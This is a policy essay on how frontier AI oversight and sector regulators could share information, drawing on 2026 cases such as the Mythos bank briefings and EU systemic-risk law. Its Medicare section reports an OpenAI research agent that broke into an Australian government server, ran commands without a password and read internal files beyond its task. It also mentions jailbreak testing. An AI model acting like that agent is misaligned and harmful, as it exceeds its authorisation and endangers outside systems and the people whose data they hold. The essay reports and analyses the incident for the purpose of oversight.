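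Congress has the same difficulty in organising its work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, has not ruled out a select committee for AI. Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee leaders had lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both chambers but lost the Democratic leadership contest to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. Existing committees know their fields, much as sector monitors would. But a bill on frontier models touches commerce, defence and intelligence, and a chairman protecting his jurisdiction over one of these has little reason to yield to the others.

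### Safeguards for each arrangement

The usual measures for restraining an overbearing authority differ from those that help scattered agencies work together. Most of these measures also have drawbacks.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Officials single out one company | Rules can fall behind new abilities |
| Judicial review | Officials act without legal grounds or evidence | A company may be reluctant to sue its supervisor |
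| Expiry dates | An emergency measure becomes permanent | The danger may last longer than the order |
| Several independent evaluators | One office's mistake decides the outcome | They may disagree or share a blind spot |
| Lead coordinator | Each agency assumes another is responsible | Some of the dangers of central power return |
| Duties to share data | Each agency sees only part of a danger | More people can leak company secrets |
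| Common standards | Agencies repeat tests or reach conflicting results | An error in the standard affects everyone |

Published rules would have made the largest difference in June. Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what standards and evidence were behind his decision and whether he might restrict other models (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). A published rule could have settled both questions in advance without revealing the details of a classified test. Anthropic would also have known what it had to repair.

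The dispute with the Pentagon shows that courts can act quickly. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and a judge blocked most of the government's measures on 26 March. But the company did not sue over the export order, because it wanted its models back quickly and needed the Commerce Department's goodwill to get them. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, did sue over its lost access, according to another analysis on Mondaq. Since a developer may depend on the agency it would have to sue, it is useful to let customers bring a challenge and to require officials to justify an order to a judge even if nobody sues.

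An expiry date puts the burden on those who want to keep a restriction. The Biden administration's rule on AI exports, which included a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of advanced closed models, had no expiry date. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would stop enforcing the rule, but more than a year later the text was still in the federal code, so officials could have revived it without warning. Lutnick's letter had no end date either, whereas the suspension power in the FRONTIER Act would lapse unless the government renewed it.

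Independent evaluators help with both kinds of failure. Before Fable's release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and Amazon's researchers still found something new. Some duplication is therefore worthwhile. Several evaluators might also have reassured officials that the jailbreak was minor, or persuaded Anthropic that it was not. But they need to test different things, because teams running the same attacks will tend to miss the same flaw.

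In 2010, Congress responded to the failures of 2008 by abolishing the Office of Thrift Supervision and creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council, where the main financial regulators meet to coordinate under the Treasury secretary. Congress also created a research office that can demand data from financial companies. The regulators kept their separate powers. A similar arrangement for AI would concentrate much less authority than a single licensing agency, but a coordinator who can only call meetings may be unable to stop a dispute like the one over Washington Mutual.

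### Which mistakes are easier to reverse?

A wrongly blocked model is fairly easy to restore, because the developer still has the weights. Fable came back after 19 days, though its users lost access in the meantime and some foreign customers may never fully trust an American supplier again. A wrongly permitted release can be much worse. If a closed model helps someone start a pandemic, the developer can withdraw it, but that does not help the people already infected.

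The gaps left by divided authority resemble that second case. Congress closed the thrift office within a few years of the crisis, but it could not undo the foreclosures and job losses. A country can recover from an ordinary banking crisis or a cyberattack and write better rules, but it would not have that chance after either kind of catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes.

Temporary restrictions have an advantage over inaction when the possible harm is permanent and the evidence is reasonably good, but they lose it if the authority to impose them becomes permanent. Voters and judges can correct a bad licensing decision only while they have power over the people who made it. A government with exclusive use of the most capable models would depend less on the officials, soldiers and companies that might refuse an improper order, and it could use the same models to watch its critics.

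Dependence on another country falls between these cases. A hospital can change suppliers in months, but building data centres and power stations takes years, and many national projects start from American or Chinese models anyway. The United Arab Emirates, for example, built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen. Developers of such models may have to wait for a foreign company to release the next version of the base model.

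## How frontier oversight and sector monitoring could be joined

Sudden and gradual dangers can have separate supervisors as long as neither supervisor needs the other's information. Some problems roughly meet this condition. A labour ministry can track job losses without seeing a developer's test results, and a frontier supervisor can check whether a model resists being switched off without consulting a bank. But in two cases in 2026, one organisation needed information that another had, and received it late or incomplete.

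### Mythos and the banks

Anthropic gave only a small group of vetted companies access to Mythos Preview after internal tests showed how well it could find software flaws. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell privately briefed the chief executives of five of the most important American banks, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* in the Yale Journal on Regulation. RTÉ reported that Anthropic had also been discussing the model's cyber abilities with American officials.

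For large American banks, this improvised arrangement worked well. By mid-May those with early access were fixing scores of weaknesses that Mythos had found. Supervisors elsewhere had to seek out information. In mid-April the European Central Bank (ECB) was still gathering information about the model, according to *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (Insurance Journal, 2026). *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (Noonan and Hertzberg, 2026) reported that on 20 April the Financial Stability Board (FSB) was asking its members about the risks. Euro-area banks heard some of the findings second-hand from an American bank that had tested the model, according to CPO Magazine. On 18 May, nearly six weeks after the Washington meeting, Reuters cited a report that Anthropic would brief the FSB at the request of its chair, Andrew Bailey.

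European supervisors knew Mythos was dangerous because Anthropic had said so publicly, but they lacked details of the flaws it could find in their own banks' systems. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Frank Elderson of the ECB told banks this was "not an excuse for inaction". A bank can indeed speed up its repairs without knowing which flaw attackers will try first, but a general warning doesn't help it much in deciding which old systems to replace.

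The financial sector also had to pass information to whoever controlled model releases. Bailey wrote in his August letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that many jurisdictions had no protocols for managing how companies develop, release and deploy frontier models. Fitzgerald (2026) quotes him in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* as saying that this raised the risks for finance "and beyond". Few of the officials he asked to support safer releases have a frontier developer in their country.

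In final guidance published in October, the FSB tells financial firms to decide in advance when an AI agent must get human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. That may prevent accidents inside banks, but it doesn't affect when a developer releases a model.

### The Medicare breach

In the second case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read internal files and wrote a small test file to the server, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's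 Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The harm seems to have been small, but the prime minister's office did not hear about the incident for three months.

| Step | Time taken | What slowed it |
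|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's discovery of it | About 8 weeks | OpenAI found it only in a later review of billions of test and training runs |
| From discovery to OpenAI's email | About 4 weeks | OpenAI said it was checking the facts |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 9 days | Staff checked the mailbox once a day, then had to confirm the flaw |

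A legal deadline would have shortened only the delay between OpenAI learning of the breach and reporting it. If the deadline had been 15 days, as the AI Kill Switch Act would set for qualifying incidents, Australia would have learned of the breach roughly two weeks sooner. To save more time, OpenAI would have had to notice what its agent was doing while the test was running.

OpenAI sent its email to a public address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs. The agency's minister, Katy Gallagher, admitted that the address also attracts hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. A dedicated contact would have helped, as would a rule that Services Australia tell the AI Safety Institute about such emails at once, since the institute might have helped it judge whether the message was genuine.

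On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases. It left out the Medicare breach, apparently because cases affecting outsiders go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying publication makes sense while attackers can still exploit a flaw, but that is a poor reason to delay telling the organisation that has to fix it.

Services Australia had also failed to notice the intrusion, so better monitoring of the health sector might have caught it before OpenAI did. But TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reported that the agent may have affected three other bodies: the health institute it tried first, a state health department and a state office for crime statistics. Each could have seen only some odd traffic on its own website, while OpenAI's records could show that the same agent was behind all of it.

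The connection might have helped outside Australia too. The breach came eight days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm that preceded the Hugging Face attack. Staff who knew that another agent had just broken into a government website might have taken that alarm more seriously.

### What the tiered framework leaves open

Kasirzadeh gives only a few sentences to her tiered framework, in which sector monitors would work alongside a central overseer of advanced AI. The framework would build on existing institutions and add the ability to track how risks accumulate.

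In a footnote, she describes four existing styles of risk regulation and suggests that AI needs a mixture of them. In one, a central evaluator decides how much risk to tolerate, scores companies and inspects those with the highest scores. Another relies on public participation. She doesn't say which style suits which tier and leaves most of the links between the tiers undefined.

Someone would have to set the thresholds at which a warning leads to action. A health regulator is well placed to judge how long hospitals can manage without an AI supplier, but it has no basis for deciding what to do if half the country's hospitals and a third of its banks come to rely on the same one, because the danger depends on both sectors.

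Someone would also have to combine the data. The central supervisor could do it, since it understands the models best and would already receive developers' incident reports. But it would then hold the secrets of both developers and their customers, and an agency busy with release decisions could easily neglect slow trends. Another option is a council of regulators, like the one Congress created for finance in 2010. It would need its own staff and the right to demand data. Without these, its members might only exchange summaries of what each already knew.

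The power to act is the hardest to share. A bank supervisor can order a bank to prepare for the loss of a supplier but cannot order a developer to repair a model. European financial law suggests a compromise, since an authority that receives a recommendation from the European Systemic Risk Board must act on it or explain why it has not. Under a similar rule for AI, a request like Bailey's could go to the developer's supervisor, who would have to answer him. This would not give every sector a veto over new models, which would be harmful if most of the sectors' alarms were false.

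### Two European laws on systemic risk

The European Union already has one law for large platforms and another for advanced AI models, and both use the term "systemic risk". The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers services such as social networks and search engines.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
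| What counts as systemic risk | An open list, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children | Large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models, with a significant effect on the EU market |
| How the harm spreads | From user to user | Into products built on the model |

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that the older DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. Research on finance places such risk in the interactions between institutions, whereas the AI Act places it in the capabilities of a single model. On the paper's reading, even a severe danger does not count as systemic under the AI Act if old and new models pose it equally. A model could also lose its classification when more capable ones overtake it, even if just as many people still used it.

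Their example of false answers shows the problem. Newer models generally make fewer factual errors, so it is hard to argue that the risk is specific to the most advanced ones. But if a model's error rate halves and its use grows tenfold, people receive five times as many false answers, and a monitor of cumulative harm would track that total.

The code of practice that guides developers under the AI Act also focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers are supposed to consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that developers will give these much attention.

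The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) both apply when a platform builds in an AI model. Under a recital (an explanatory passage) in the AI Act, a model inside a very large platform is presumed to meet the AI Act's duties if the platform meets the DSA's, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if the companies examine the model and the platform together. They cite the Grok chatbot, which produced sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. Testing the model alone could show that it makes such images, but not how quickly they would spread on X.

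They would drop both the link to the most advanced models and the requirement of an effect on the EU market. They would still let lawmakers reserve the heaviest duties for certain models, for example to spare small companies. This distinction is sensible because lawmakers can recognise a danger without making every developer responsible for it.

A wider definition has drawbacks, however. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge earlier criticism that the DSA's open list leaves too much to political pressure and negotiation with platforms. They would count large-scale discrimination, false answers and environmental damage as systemic risks, and a regulator that had to assess all of these might have less time for cyberattacks.

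Broader company assessments would also miss some interactions between models. Systemic risk can arise when several models fail together, and no developer can assess this properly because it doesn't know which of its rivals' models its customers also use. Europe would still need a public body to collect that information.

### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

National arrangements would not have been enough in either of the 2026 cases, because the developers were American and many of the organisations that needed the information were not. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate".

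The alerts could supply part of what was missing in the Medicare case. But the Paris Call sets no deadlines, so OpenAI could again take four weeks to report a breach without breaking its promise. It also sets no common limit on risk, so two signatories could disagree about whether the same test result should delay a release. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That is very little time for a detailed treaty, given that the EU, which already had a parliament and courts, took more than three years to pass the AI Act. Governments could more realistically use the year to agree on whom a developer should contact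 in each country and how soon it must notify an organisation attacked by its model.

### Following one finding through a joined system

Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model can break into a remote-access program used by banks, water companies and hospitals. The developer tells the central supervisor within days, and the supervisor's own testers reproduce the result. Without this check, one faulty test could lead thousands of organisations to make emergency repairs they don't need.

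The supervisor first contacts the program's maker, which has to write the fix, and then the bodies that oversee each sector. These bodies need to know which program is affected and how quickly an attack could work, but they don't need to know the attack method. The Yale Journal on Regulation essay proposes a formal procedure for briefings like the one on 7 April. Such a procedure could settle in advance whom to contact, including supervisors abroad.

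Each sector body then finds out who uses the program and how long repairs will take. In this invented example, banks need 4 weeks, water companies 16 and hospitals 26. The supervisor expects open-weight models to match the new ability in 20 weeks, whatever happens to this model. The table shows how many weeks each sector would be exposed to attack before finishing its repairs.

| Sector | Release after 4 weeks | Release after 16 weeks | Release after 20 weeks or later |
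|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water companies | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospitals | 22 | 10 | 6 |

Waiting 16 weeks instead of 4 protects the water companies completely and spares the hospitals 12 weeks of exposure. Waiting another four weeks helps only the hospitals, and waiting past week 20 helps no one because attackers can use an open model by then. The hospitals therefore need other protection, such as switching off remote access until they finish their repairs. A supervisor that consulted only the banks would probably have released the model after four weeks.

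In practice, the developer would have intermediate options, such as letting vetted defenders use the model first or releasing it publicly with safeguards that block most attacks. The forecast for open models could be wrong by months, so the supervisor would need to revise the date as new evidence came in.

After the release, a hospital tells the health regulator about a break-in, and the regulator passes the report to the central supervisor. The supervisor asks the developer to search its logs. If the attacker used the model, the developer can close the account, strengthen the safeguards and help identify other targets. If the developer finds nothing in the logs, the attacker may have used another tool, and restricting this model further might achieve little. Over several years, such reports could also show whether hospitals were recovering from attacks more slowly, which would be evidence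 of accumulating risk.

Sector regulators can also pass findings to the central supervisor. If the health regulator learned that most hospitals relied on one model to decide which patients to treat first, the supervisor would need to know this before ordering the model's shutdown. The supervisor might then give hospitals time to switch to a backup, or let them keep using the model while suspending it for everyone else.

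This system would do much less about unemployment or public distrust. A test before release is unlikely to measure either, and delaying one model for a few months would hardly affect them. Developers could still supply data on which industries use their models and for what kinds of work. Labour ministries and election officials would have to decide how to respond.

### Open weights, leaks and scarce staff

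An open-weight developer could take part in every step up to the release, but after that nobody could withdraw the model or search its logs. The supervisor would therefore have only one chance to get the timing right. Supporters of nonproliferation would probably hold the weights back until the hospitals were ready. Supporters of open models could object that some hospitals may never be ready, and that small organisations left off the list of vetted defenders need the model too.

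Foreign developers might ignore the system. Even so, when a closed model shows a dangerous ability, sector bodies could take it as a sign that open models will soon have it too, and start preparing immediately. Both camps could support this preparation, even if they disagreed about the release.

Warnings can leak as well. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) described the private meeting of 7 April three days later. That leak revealed a general concern, but a leaked warning about a particular program would show attackers where to look. If a supervisor told fewer people, more organisations would be left unprotected, and those it told would gain an advantage over their competitors. It could also wait until a fix was ready, but frontier models can turn a published fix into an attack within hours, long before most hospitals have installed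 it.

The two kinds of oversight also compete for the same specialists. Australia's task force on the Medicare breach draws on the prime minister's department, the national cybersecurity coordinator, the Office of AI, the signals intelligence agency, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Some of the staff these bodies contribute would otherwise be testing models or helping agencies protect their systems.

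The best use of extra money depends on where information is delayed. In the Medicare case, better monitoring at OpenAI could have saved eight weeks, while a better-staffed mailbox in Canberra would have saved only days. With Mythos, the developer's tests had worked, but the results were slow to reach supervisors and banks abroad. Governments could look for such delays before the next emergency by sending a practice warning from a developer to a hospital and timing each step.
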